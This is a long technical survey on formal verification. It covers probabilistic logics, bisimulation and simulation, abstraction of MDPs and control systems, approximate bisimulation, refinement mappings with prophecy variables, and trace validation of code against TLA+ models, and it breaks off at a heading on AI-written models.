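PCTL is a version of CTL that replaces A and E with limits on probabilities. For example, P≤0.01(F crash) means that under every scheduler, the probability of reaching a crash is at most 0.01. PCTL* extends PCTL as CTL* extends CTL. Because P quantifies over all schedulers, these formulas are universal unless P is negated. The existential property "some scheduler reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9" is written ¬P<0.9(F goal).

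Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL* formulas. According to *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015), weak bisimulation, which ignores invisible steps, preserves PCTL without the next operator X. The same paper notes that algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether two states are bisimilar.

Simulation preserves fewer properties, and only from the model to the system. If A simulates C and neither gets stuck, every scheduler for C has a counterpart for A that produces the same label sequences with the same probabilities. So if either P≤0.01(F crash) or P≥0.99(F done) is true of A, it is also true of C.

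Song and colleagues define a "safe" fragment whose only probabilistic operator is an upper limit. They allow one upper limit inside another, but such nested formulas may not carry over from A to C. Suppose both systems first step to a middle state, from which C can only finish, while A can either finish or crash. Then A simulates C. P≤0.5(X crash) is true in C's middle state and false in A's, so "the next state satisfies P≤0.5(X crash) with probability 0" is true of A and false of C. Lower limits can be nested safely, as long as "not" appears only before basic facts.

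For Markov chains, states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas are bisimilar, but Song and colleagues show that this fails for systems with choice. In their example, state s offers the first two of the following distributions over three final outcomes, and state r offers all three distributions.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second option | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
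| Extra option | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For any set of outcomes, the extra option's probability lies between those of the other two, so it changes no minimum or maximum, and the two states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. They are not bisimilar, because no mixture of the first two options gives the third. An equal mixture matches the third option's probability for outcome 1 but not for outcome 2, to which it gives 0.35.

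A variant of the example separates PCTL from PCTL*. In this variant, the system stays in outcome 1 for another step with probability 0.6, stays in outcome 3 with probability 0.5, and always leaves outcome 2. The largest probability of spending the next two steps in outcomes 1 or 3 is 0.38 from s and 0.39 from r. PCTL* can express this two-step condition, but no PCTL formula distinguishes s from r. By contrast, CTL and CTL* distinguish the same pairs of finite systems.

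Song and colleagues define relations that are looser than Segala and Lynch's and match PCTL and PCTL* exactly, which allows smaller models. Most of these looser relations, unlike Segala and Lynch's, are not preserved when components run in parallel, so an engineer who wants to verify components separately still needs the stricter ones.

### Bounds from an abstract MDP

Existential abstraction works for MDPs much as it does for transition systems. It merges states into groups and adds up the probabilities of moving to states in the same group. Each abstract state then has every resulting distribution that is available in at least one of its concrete states. The abstract model simulates the system because a weight function can pair each concrete next state with the abstract state that represents it.

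Every scheduler for the system therefore has a counterpart in the model, but the model may have further schedulers that match nothing in the system. For any set of target states that the abstraction keeps separate from the rest,

model's minimum ≤ true minimum ≤ true maximum ≤ model's maximum.

If the model's maximum probability of a crash is 0.01, the real system's is at most 0.01. If the model's minimum probability of finishing is 0.99, the real system's is at least 0.99. But the real system may have no scheduler that achieves the model's maximum.

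We can turn the four-state machine into a Markov chain by giving its steps probabilities. Idle leads to busy-a with probability 0.9 and to busy-b with 0.1, and busy-a leads to off or back to idle with 0.5 each. The probability x of reaching off from idle satisfies x = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5x), so it is about 0.82. The three-state model merges busy-a and busy-b into busy, where we can choose either busy-a's distribution or busy-b's step back to busy with probability 1. Always choosing the first gives probability 1 of reaching off and always choosing the second gives 0, so the merged model only bounds the probability between 0 and 1.

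Averaging the merged states' distributions instead would give a misleading answer. Busy would lead to off with probability 0.25, to idle with 0.25 and to itself with 0.5, so the averaged model would reach off with probability 1. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the result from an averaged model can be either above or below the true one, so it can't be used as an upper or lower bound.

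### Separating merging from choice

In the abstract MDP, the scheduler chooses both which concrete state an abstract state stands for and which of the real system's actions to take. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, split these choices between two players. At each abstract state, player 1 picks a concrete state, and player 2 then picks one of that state's actions.

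Suppose a backup job lands on disk u or disk v with probability 0.5 each. The operator then decides whether to verify the copy. The job's probability of failure is:

| | Copy verified | Copy not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Disk u | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Disk v | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An operator who always verifies has a failure probability of 0.2, and one who never does has 0.8. If we merge u and v, the abstract MDP offers all four numbers, and its results range from 0.1 to 0.9. The game gives separate bounds for the minimum and maximum:

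| | Smallest failure probability | Largest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bounds from the abstract MDP | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Bounds from the game | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Both players minimise to give a lower bound on the true minimum. Player 1 maximises while player 2 minimises to give the upper bound, which is 0.3, the risk that remains after verifying on the worse disk. For the maximum, both players maximise to give the upper bound, and player 1 minimises while player 2 maximises to give the lower bound. The game shows that merging causes an uncertainty of only 0.2 in each result, and that the rest of the range comes from the operator's decision.

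The upper bound of 0.3 on the minimum also proves that some way of operating the system keeps the risk at 0.3 or less, which is an existential property. The abstract MDP alone cannot prove this, but the game can, because player 2 needs a good action in every concrete state that an abstract state represents, as a must transition also requires.

The game is usually much smaller than the system, because states in the same group that offer the same distributions over groups count as one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried it on Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device joining a local network picks an address at random, checks whether it is in use, and keeps it if no conflicting reply arrives in time. The abstraction records only whether an address is free or in use. With 8 existing hosts and 64 addresses, it reduced 838,905 states to 881. The longest expected time to finish was 8.23 seconds, which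 the game bounded between 8.12 and 8.30.

The bounds were looser for rare failures. The true probability of ending up with a free address was at least 0.999987, and the game gave a lower bound of 0.999938. The true probability of failure was therefore at most about 13 in a million, while the game's upper bound was about 62 in a million, nearly five times as high. The prototype also had to build the full MDP before reducing it, and a person chose the groups.

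### Refinement loops and interval models

The gap between the game's bounds shows when the abstraction needs refining. In *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues built a loop that computes the bounds, splits abstract states if the gap is too wide, and repeats. They proved that splitting never loosens the bounds. An algorithm can decide where to split by comparing the strategies behind the lower and upper bounds. *MeGARA* (2014), which extends the method to systems with random delays, relies on the fact that if the bounds differ, the strategies must differ in at least one abstract state. In the backup example, player 1 picks disk u for one bound and disk v for the other. Separating the disks makes both results exact.

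The model checker Storm has such a loop. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm derives the game directly from the program text, so it can handle models that are too large to build or even infinite.

Interval MDPs are an alternative to games. For each action and next abstract state, the model records the smallest and largest probability among the merged states. Schmidt and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.1 from one merged state and 0 from the other, so the interval is [0, 0.1]. They prove that the best and worst cases over all probabilities in the intervals enclose the true value, as the game's bounds do.

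Intervals can be less precise than a game because they don't record which probabilities occur together. Suppose two states are merged, and action a fails with probability 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while action b fails with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Each state has an action that fails with probability 0.1, and the game preserves this. In the interval model, both actions have the failure interval [0.1, 0.9], so in the worst case both fail with probability 0.9.

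In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues on standard benchmarks, games performed best. Their method groups states by the conditions on variables that explain why a property holds or fails. On many models it gave smaller abstractions whose best policies were close to optimal in the original model. Finding these conditions takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the whole MDP and then computing which conditions explain the result. The slowest part of this second step had a time limit of up to 12 hours. The effort may be worthwhile when a small model's conditions also work for a larger version. Their example of a taxi on a grid has 93 states for a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million for a 100 × 100 one.

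### Bisimulation metrics

Changing a single probability from 0.001 to 0.0010001 can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar. Engineers usually estimate probabilities from measurements, so exact equality is rare in practice. Josée Desharnais and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance, and Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup developed such distances for MDPs with rewards. In one common form, the distance between states s and t is the smallest solution of

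d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(s, a; t, a) ).

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later steps. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the smallest average distance d over all ways of dividing the probability among pairs of next states, as a weight function does. States at distance 0 are bisimilar with respect to rewards, and the best achievable discounted rewards from s and t differ by at most d(s, t).

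Without discounting, the error depends on the number of steps. Suppose two Markov chains have the same states and, from each state, the probabilities they give to any set of next states differ by at most ε. We can then run the chains together so that whenever they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. If they start in the same state, the probability that they separate within T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is no more than Tε. The probability of any event that depends only on the first T steps therefore differs between the chains by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

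For a system that fails with probability 0.001 per step, and a model of it that uses 0.002, ε is 0.001:

| Steps | Failure probability at 0.001 per step | At 0.002 per step | Difference | Bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 10% | 18% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 63 points |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 100 points |

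The bound is nearly exact for short runs but almost uninformative for long ones. The actual difference peaks at about 25 points after about 690 steps, then shrinks because both systems eventually fail.

A small difference ε in per-step probabilities can still make a large difference in the long run if one of the probabilities is 0. A system that cannot fail has probability 0 of ever failing, while one that fails with probability one in a billion at each step eventually fails with probability 1. So however small ε is, it gives no useful bound on "never fails" without a time limit. A discounted metric still gives a finite bound, but on a quantity that gives later failures less weight. With γ = 0.99, a failure 1,000 steps ahead counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one.

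### Limited observers and models learned from data

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas when information about the system is incomplete. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) merges histories that a limited observer can hardly tell apart. The observer is a controller that has a fixed number of memory states and acts for T steps. The distance between two histories is the largest Wasserstein distance, over all such controllers, between the distributions of observations that follow them.

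If merged histories are at most ε apart, merging changes the expected total reward of any of these controllers by at most L·T·ε, where L measures how much rewards can differ between histories with similar future observations. The controller that is best in the merged model then has an expected total reward in the original model within 2L·T·ε of the best achievable by these controllers.

L can be large when rewards depend on something hidden. In the standard "Tiger" problem, an agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before it opens one, and it loses 100 points if it opens the wrong door. Since the agent cannot see where the tiger is, L can be as high as 110, and Nixon calls the resulting bound vacuous. Two situations can look alike to an observer even though only one is dangerous, so a safety requirement has to refer to something the abstraction preserves.

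Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build interval MDPs for systems whose equations are unknown. They divide the state space into regions and observe sample steps from each. They use a known limit on how fast the system's response can vary to enlarge each observed result into a box that covers where any state in the region could have gone under the same random disturbance. The fraction of boxes that lie inside a target region gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the fraction that touch it gives an upper bound. They then widen these bounds to allow for the finite number of samples. With 95% confidence, all the intervals are correct at once, and the worst case in the model is a lower bound for the real system.

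They also reduce memory use by storing a separate set of intervals for each coordinate, which requires the random disturbances to be independent across coordinates. For a robot with four state variables and a state space divided into 810,000 regions, memory use fell from about 80 gigabytes to 3.4 gigabytes. For a simulated unicycle that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 86% to 92% with 25,000 samples for each combination of region and action, and from 0.09% to 27% with 1,000 samples.

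No finite number of samples can rule out a transition, so every interval has an upper limit above 0. In the worst case, the system then has a small chance of entering an unsafe region at every step. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0, for every controller and any amount of data, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe. Requirements with a time limit generally avoid this problem. Supplying a limit on the size of the disturbances can also help, because the model can then exclude transitions that would need a larger disturbance.

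## Continuous systems and controllers, from 1990

The state of a robot arm, a vehicle or a chemical plant consists of real numbers such as angles, speeds and temperatures. There are infinitely many such states, so partition refinement may never terminate. These systems usually have a controller, which chooses inputs while wind, friction and other disturbances also affect the system. Engineers want to know whether some controller can guarantee a goal whatever the disturbances are. Simulation and bisimulation can't answer this, because they don't distinguish the controller's inputs from the disturbances.

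### Timed automata and other systems with finite models

Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced timed automata in 1990. A timed automaton has finitely many locations and a few clocks, which all run at the same speed. A step between locations may require a condition such as x ≤ 2, which compares a clock with a whole number, and it may reset clocks to zero. Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, but Alur and Dill found a finite bisimilar model. They merge two states with the same location if:

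- each clock has the same whole-number part in both states, or is in both beyond the largest number the automaton compares it with;
- among the clocks not beyond that number, the same ones read exactly a whole number;
- the fractional parts of these clocks are in the same order.

If the automaton has one clock and compares it only with whole numbers up to 2, the clock values at each location fall into six groups: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and more than 2.

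The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, y reaches 1 before x does. If x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, y also reaches 1 first, but after a longer wait. Merged states can therefore pass through the same groups in the same order, but after different waits. To check a deadline, the engineer adds a clock that measures the elapsed time. To check liveness, a fairness constraint has to exclude runs on which time never passes some limit. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

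Small changes to the clocks can make such a model impossible to construct. If clocks can pause and resume, no algorithm can decide in general whether the automaton can reach a given location.

Even a simple continuous system may have no finite bisimilar model. Let x start anywhere from 0 up to but not including 1, and let each step double x and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. An observer sees only whether x is below ½. The labels along a run give the binary digits of the starting value. Two different starting values differ in some digit, so no two states are bisimilar, and partition refinement cuts the interval into 2, 4, 8 and more pieces without ever finishing. Long, Su and colleagues note in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) that merging the states of a continuous system gives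 a bisimilar model only if the system's dynamics have a special structure.

### Alternating simulation

In 1998 Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi defined alternating simulation, which treats a system as a game. In each state the controller picks an input, and the disturbance then picks one of the next states that this input allows. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, give a version for control systems. With exact labels, a relation R between a concrete system C and an abstract model A is an alternating simulation if it relates every initial state of C to one of A, related states have the same labels, and the following holds whenever R relates s to a:

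- for every input u that the controller has at a, there is an input v at s such that,
- for every next state s′ that the disturbance can pick after v, u can lead from a to some a′ that R relates to s′.

The system must match the model's inputs, and the model must match the system's disturbances. In ordinary simulation, the model must match both the system's inputs and its disturbances.

If the controller can force a goal in A, it can also force it in C, as long as neither system gets stuck. This holds for any goal expressible in LTL, including liveness goals, because the controller of C can keep track of a state of A while it runs. In each round it looks up the input that the winning strategy for A prescribes, applies the matching input to C, observes C's next state, and moves to a matching state of A. The resulting run of A follows the winning strategy, so it satisfies the goal, and C's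 run does too because it has the same labels.

"The controller has a winning strategy" is an existential claim. It carries over from A to C because C can match every input of A, much as every concrete state can match a must transition. The controller may still have a winning strategy in C when it has none in A. Alternating bisimulation rules this out by requiring the matching in both directions.

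The example of a drone shows why ordinary simulation is not enough. The drone has two states, "hovering" and "landed", and once landed it stays landed. In the model, the controller can give a hovering drone two inputs: "hold", which keeps it hovering, and "land", which always lands it. The real drone has only the input "descend", after which it either lands or goes on hovering, depending on the wind.

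The two systems have the same states and steps, so they are bisimilar and agree on every CTL* formula. But the controller can force a landing only in the model, because the wind can keep the real drone in the air forever. Alternating simulation fails because the only concrete input that could match "land" is "descend", which may leave the drone hovering, while "land" never does.

Suppose the real drone also has a "full power" input that always lands it, and the model's only input while hovering is "land". Alternating simulation then holds, so the real controller can force a landing. However, the model no longer simulates the drone, because the model has no step that leaves the drone hovering. AF landed is true of the model but false of the drone, which is certain to land only if the controller uses full power. So a model can be suitable for finding a strategy but not for proving universal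 properties.

### Approximate bisimulation

Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced approximate bisimulation in 2007. Instead of requiring equal labels, it allows related states to differ by up to a fixed error ε. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, state the definition for systems in which every state has exactly one next state. A relation is an ε-approximate bisimulation if:

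- every initial state of either system is related to an initial state of the other;
- the next states of related states are related;
- related states are at most ε apart.

The distances for MDPs that discount later steps give less weight to late errors, but here the bound ε applies equally at every step.

Suppose a room's temperature starts between 16 and 24 degrees and moves halfway towards 20 at each step. The model has 41 states, from 16.0 to 24.0 in steps of 0.2. It applies the same rule and rounds the result to the nearest state, rounding up in a tie, which changes it by at most 0.1. If the room and the model differ by at most 0.2 before a step, halving reduces the difference to at most 0.1 and rounding adds at most 0.1, so they stay within ε = 0.2 of each other at every later step.

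Suppose the temperature must be below 20.5 from the fifth step on. The model's highest run is 24, 22, 21, 20.6, 20.4, 20.2, and then stays at 20.2. The real temperature is at most 0.2 higher than the model's, so it is at most 20.4 from the fifth step on. The property carries over because its margin in the model, 0.3, is larger than this error.

If the limit were 20.3, the margin would be only 0.1 and the check would be inconclusive, although the real room is at most 20.125 degrees by then. A grid ten times finer, with 401 states, reduces the error to 0.02, which is enough to prove this property too. But no grid is fine enough to settle a property that has no margin. For example, starting from 16, the model reaches exactly 20 degrees after five steps, while the real temperature approaches 20 but never reaches it.

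Falsehood carries over with a margin too. If the model exceeds the limit by more than ε at some step, so does the room.

The error stays bounded because the dynamics shrink differences between states. If each step multiplies these differences by a factor c below 1 and rounding adds at most γ, then ε = γ/(1 − c) is enough. With c = 0.9, the error can reach 10γ. With c = 1, rounding errors can add up without limit. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its runs converge in a suitably uniform way. Coppola and colleagues recall the general theorem that, for such a system on a bounded set of states, a fine enough grid achieves any ε > 0. The grid may be very large, since 100 values for each of six variables give 10¹² states.

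### Controllers that see only the abstract state

Alternating simulation lets the matching input depend on the exact concrete state, which real sensors may not provide. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, illustrate the problem with a three-state system. It can be pictured as a robot that is at a goal, to the left of it or to the right. From either side, driving towards the goal reaches it, and driving away leaves the robot against a wall.

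Suppose the model merges the two spots into one state, "beside", and has an input that always leads from there to the goal. Alternating simulation holds, because driving right matches this input from the left spot and driving left matches it from the right spot. But a controller that receives only the state "beside" can choose the wrong direction and leave the robot where it is, which cannot happen in the model.

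Alternating simulation can also make the controller very large. The controller must track the model's state while it runs, so it contains the whole model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

Reissig and colleagues solve both problems with feedback refinement relations. Whenever such a relation relates a concrete state s to an abstract state a:

- every input available at a is also available at s;
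- if the controller applies such an input, then for every next state s′ of s, every abstract state related to s′ is a possible next state of a.

The model and the system thus use the same input, which has to work for every concrete state that the abstract state a represents. The second condition covers every abstract state related to s′, because an imprecise sensor might report any of them near a boundary between cells. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes these relations as a special case of alternating simulation.

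With a feedback refinement relation, a controller designed for the model can run unchanged on the real system, with only a device added to convert measurements to abstract states. The controller then enforces on the real system any linear-time requirement that it enforces on the model, provided the requirement is translated correctly into abstract states. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that the relation must be a feedback refinement relation if every controller for the model can be connected in this way without producing behaviour that the model lacks.

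The drawback is a less precise model. For the robot, the model must now include the inputs "left" and "right", and either may lead to the goal or back to "beside". In reality, driving right and then left always reaches the goal, but this can't be proved from the model because it allows the robot to stay "beside" forever. The same kind of false loop makes finite over-approximations lose liveness.

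### Results from 2025 and 2026

Coppola and colleagues let the permitted error vary from state to state. An example is a system that doubles x at every step and can start from any x ≥ 1. A model with the states 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on works if the permitted error is a third of the abstract value. The states then cover the intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on, and doubling takes each interval exactly to the next. No single ε works for this system, because doubling eventually makes any difference larger than ε.

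This model is infinite, but on a bounded range a varying error allows a smaller finite model than a uniform error does. For x between 1 and 16, 8 states are enough if the permitted error grows from 0.5 to 3 or more, whereas a uniform error of 0.5 needs 32.

Their algorithm proposes cells and errors from sample steps, and a solver then searches the whole range of states for a violation. They prove that a suitable finite model exists for a system that settles at an equilibrium if runs that start close together stay close. The system doesn't have to meet the stronger condition of incremental stability.

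On one standard example, the algorithm needed 171 states, compared with 400 for a uniform grid. An earlier method by Tazaki and others also varied the error and gave smaller models on another system. At the smallest error, its model had 491 states instead of 1,431, but the method took 148 seconds instead of 93. All these tests had only two state variables and no control inputs, and Coppola and colleagues report that the solver scales poorly with dimension.

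Saharsh and colleagues handle systems with many variables by abstracting each component separately and then combining the models. They tested this on a building with ten rooms and two heaters. With six temperature cells per room, the combined model has about 60 million states. It took 1.6 seconds to construct, compared with 343 seconds for abstracting the whole building at once. With only two cells per room, the whole-building method was faster, at 0.2 seconds against 1.4. In a ring of rooms with five cells each, the component method handled 14 rooms in 36 seconds, while the whole-building method failed beyond ten.

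The combined error bound requires the rooms to be incrementally stable and to affect each other only weakly. If each room's model has error ε, the error left after one step plus the effect of a 3ε mismatch in the neighbours' temperatures must not exceed ε. The constants for the ten-room building are 0.947 for the first effect and 0.976 for the second, so the total is 0.947ε + 0.976 × 3ε, or nearly 4ε, and the building doesn't meet the condition. Saharsh and colleagues instead calculate the error for a building with a heater in every room, weaker coupling between rooms and 190 cells per room. The fast timings and the error bound therefore come from different models. The guarantee also applies to mean temperatures, not to the probability that a particular run stays in the safe range.

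Long and colleagues obtain an exact bisimulation by moving the whole grid along with the dynamics, so that states that start in the same cell stay together. Most methods round to the same fixed grid after every step, so states from one cell can end up in several. The moving-grid model is a tree with a new grid for every sequence of inputs. The tree is infinite in general, but finite if the plan has a limited number of steps. The method requires linear dynamics whose matrix is invertible and diagonalizable.

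They used it to plan arm movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They assumed that each command adds a fixed amount to the joint positions, so the model's cells form an ordinary grid. Building the model took 50 minutes. For each new task, they only changed which cells were labeled unsafe or part of the goal, which took about 10 milliseconds, and then searched for a plan, which took about 100 milliseconds. The robot grasped an object, pressed a lift button and picked a berry without a collision, but performed each task only once.

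A cell is labelled unsafe if any arm position in it could hit an obstacle, and labelled as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the target region. The planner can therefore reject a safe movement, even though the model is bisimilar to the assumed dynamics. The real arm doesn't follow commands exactly. Long and colleagues measured an error of 1 centimetre at the hand and enlarged every obstacle by that amount, so the guarantee depends on the error staying within this margin and on the cameras locating the obstacles correctly.

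## Showing that running code matches its model, 1988 to 2026

Every preservation theorem assumes that the right relation holds between the model and the system. Existential abstraction guarantees it by construction. But engineers often write the model separately, before the code exists or years afterwards, and then need evidence that the code matches it. There are three grades of evidence:

- A proof of the relation covers every run of the system.
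- If a tool derives the model from the code, the relation holds as long as the tool is right about what each statement of the programming language does.
- Trace validation compares recorded runs of the program with the model, and covers only those runs.

### Refinement mappings

Engineers usually prove the relation with a refinement mapping. The method was well established by the mid-1980s, and Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), worked out when it succeeds. They divide each state into a visible part, which corresponds to the labels, and an internal part. A refinement mapping is a function f from concrete states to abstract states that meets four conditions:

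- s and f(s) have the same visible part.
- If s is initial, so is f(s).
- Whenever the system can step from s to t, either the model can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.
- f turns every run of the system into a run that meets the model's liveness requirements.

Under the first three conditions, the pairs (s, f(s)) form a simulation that allows stuttering. An engineer can check these conditions one step at a time. Because they don't rule out divergence, they carry over safety properties written without X but not liveness properties. The fourth condition covers liveness, but it concerns whole runs, so proving it often takes a ranking function.

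Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, give the example of a program that reads integers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The model's internal state is the count and sum of the integers averaged so far, whereas the program stores a list of all its inputs. The function f replaces the list with its length and sum, leaving out the last input if the program has not yet output the average that includes it. Suppose the program has read 3, output 3, and then read −2. Its list is (3, −2), and f gives a count of 1 and a sum of 3, as in the model at the same point.

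### History and prophecy variables

If the roles are reversed, so that the model stores the list and the program stores only the count and the sum, the program is still correct because it produces the same outputs, but no refinement mapping exists. A count of 2 and a sum of 1 could come from the inputs 3 and −2 or from 0 and 1, so f cannot recover the list. Adding a history variable to the program solves this. The variable records every input and affects nothing else, so f can read the list from it.

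Sometimes f needs information about the future. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, a model chooses ten values at the start and then displays them one by one, while the program chooses each value only when it displays it. Both can produce the same displays, but the program's first state doesn't determine the ten values that the matching abstract state must contain. A prophecy variable supplies them. It holds a prediction of the values still to come, and the program may display only the predicted values. The prediction can be any sequence of values, so the program can still produce every display it could before.

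In a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport credits Jim Saxe with the first example in which history variables were not enough. A well-known practical case is a queue designed by Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing, discussed in Surfing Complexity's *linearizability refinement prophecy* (2024). When two processes insert items into this queue at the same time, the order of the items may depend on a later removal.

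A badly chosen prophecy variable can make a false liveness property appear true. For example, a counter might add 1 at each step and either stop at some point or run forever. Suppose an added variable predicts, as a natural number, how many steps remain. Every prediction is finite, so the extended counter must eventually stop, and a proof about it would wrongly show that the original counter must stop too. Abadi and Lamport exclude this by allowing only finitely many predictions in each state.

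A mapping can also fail to exist because the model takes more steps than the program. Suppose the model and the program are both clocks that display hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The model advances one second per step and the program advances ten, so the program has too few steps to match the model's. An auxiliary variable can add the missing stuttering steps to the program.

Abadi and Lamport proved that if every visible behaviour of the program is one that the model allows, then adding such variables always makes a refinement mapping possible, under three conditions:

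- The program's liveness requirements do not rule out any finite behaviour that its steps allow.
- Any finite visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the model's internal states.
- Whenever the model forbids a run, the visible part of the run and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show it.

Models that specify only safety properties always meet the third condition. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a general result was possible for arbitrary liveness properties.

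Even with the theorem, prophecy variables were hard to use. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define a 1988-style prophecy variable for a realistic example. Their newer version predicts which of several actions will happen next. For example, if a program may discard an input instead of processing it, the variable predicts "do" or "undo", and the mapping treats an input marked "undo" as if it had never arrived.

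### Forward and backward simulation

Nancy Lynch and Frits Vaandrager gave a systematic account of these methods in 1995, using relations instead of functions. Their forward simulation is essentially the simulation of the earlier sections, with invisible steps allowed. A backward simulation matches steps from the end of a run towards its beginning. Leaving out invisible steps, a relation R between concrete and abstract states with the same labels is a backward simulation if:

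- R relates every concrete state to at least one abstract state;
- R relates initial concrete states only to initial abstract states;
- whenever the system can step from s to s′ and R relates s′ to a′, the model can step to a′ from some a that R relates to s.

Suppose the open vending machine is the system and the split machine, which fixes the drink when the customer pays, is the model. The model does not simulate the system, but there is a backward simulation, which relates the open machine's paid state to both paid states of the split machine. If the open machine serves tea, we trace the step back to the tea-only state, and if it serves coffee, to the coffee-only state. Both states are reachable from "ready".

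Applying the third condition repeatedly turns any finite concrete run into an abstract run with the same labels. This also works for infinite runs if R relates each concrete state to only finitely many abstract states. LTL properties therefore carry over from model to system, but ACTL* properties may not; for example, AX(AX tea ∨ AX coffee) doesn't carry over between these two machines. ACTL* properties may also fail to carry over in proofs that use prophecy variables, because a guess made at payment turns the open machine into the split one. History variables avoid this problem because they don't change the system's choices.

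### Proofs about code and models derived from it

Programmers have proved such relations for real code, but with great effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Experts spent years on the machine-checked proof that it meets its specification for every input.

When a translator derives models from code automatically, its developers need to prove the translator correct once, instead of proving each model correct. They can prove that it handles each construct of the programming language correctly, then extend the result to whole programs by induction, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. If a translation rule turns out to be wrong, correcting it corrects every model that depends on it.

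AI has made it much easier to prove properties of code directly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They still depend on a model, but of the processor and operating system rather than the program. They also assume the code is single-threaded, so they don't cover distributed systems, where many machines act at once.

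### Comparing recorded runs with the model

For distributed systems, engineers mostly use trace validation. Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, explains that the model and the program differ so much in detail, and in what counts as one step, that refinement proofs are "tedious, if possible at all". Trace validation works as follows:

1. Engineers add code that logs certain events and the values of certain variables.
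2. They run the program, in tests or in production, and collect the logs.
3. A model checker searches for a run of the model that agrees with each log.
4. If there is none, the engineers look for an error in the program, the model or the logging.

The log usually omits some variables, so the checker may have to consider many candidate runs. It needs only one that fits the log, so it helps to follow one candidate to the end before trying others. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that this cut the time to validate one trace of the framework, a Microsoft system, from an hour to under a second. The framework's engineers later applied the method to a second model in about a week of work, with little help from specialists.

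If a faithful log matches no run of the model, the relation between the code and the model does not hold. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLAPlus Tools* lists a bug that causes such a mismatch in an implementation of Raft, a protocol with which servers agree on a common sequence of commands. A candidate for leader needs votes from a majority of servers, but the code rounded half the number of servers down instead of up. In a cluster of five, a candidate would need only two votes instead of three, so two servers could both win.

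Matching logs do not prove the relation, however many there are. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million possible runs, so after a thousand different matching logs, more than 99.9% of the runs remain unchecked. If the logs are independent random samples of production runs, a thousand matches justify 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs fall outside the model. This gives little assurance about rare combinations of failures, where bugs in distributed systems tend to be.

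Every log is finite, so no log can refute a liveness property. Matching logs also don't show that the program can do everything the model can, so AG EF reset may hold for the model but not for the program.

Logs that match the model are also weak evidence if the model allows too much. A model that allows every step matches every log but satisfies hardly any safety properties. The evidence is strongest when the model is strict enough to satisfy the property and still matches the logs.

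The model may also be too coarse. ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, uses several concurrent operations to carry out what the protocol's model treats as one step. Checking that model cannot reveal a bug that arises when other operations run between these. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports such gaps between model and code in many projects.

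### AI-written models

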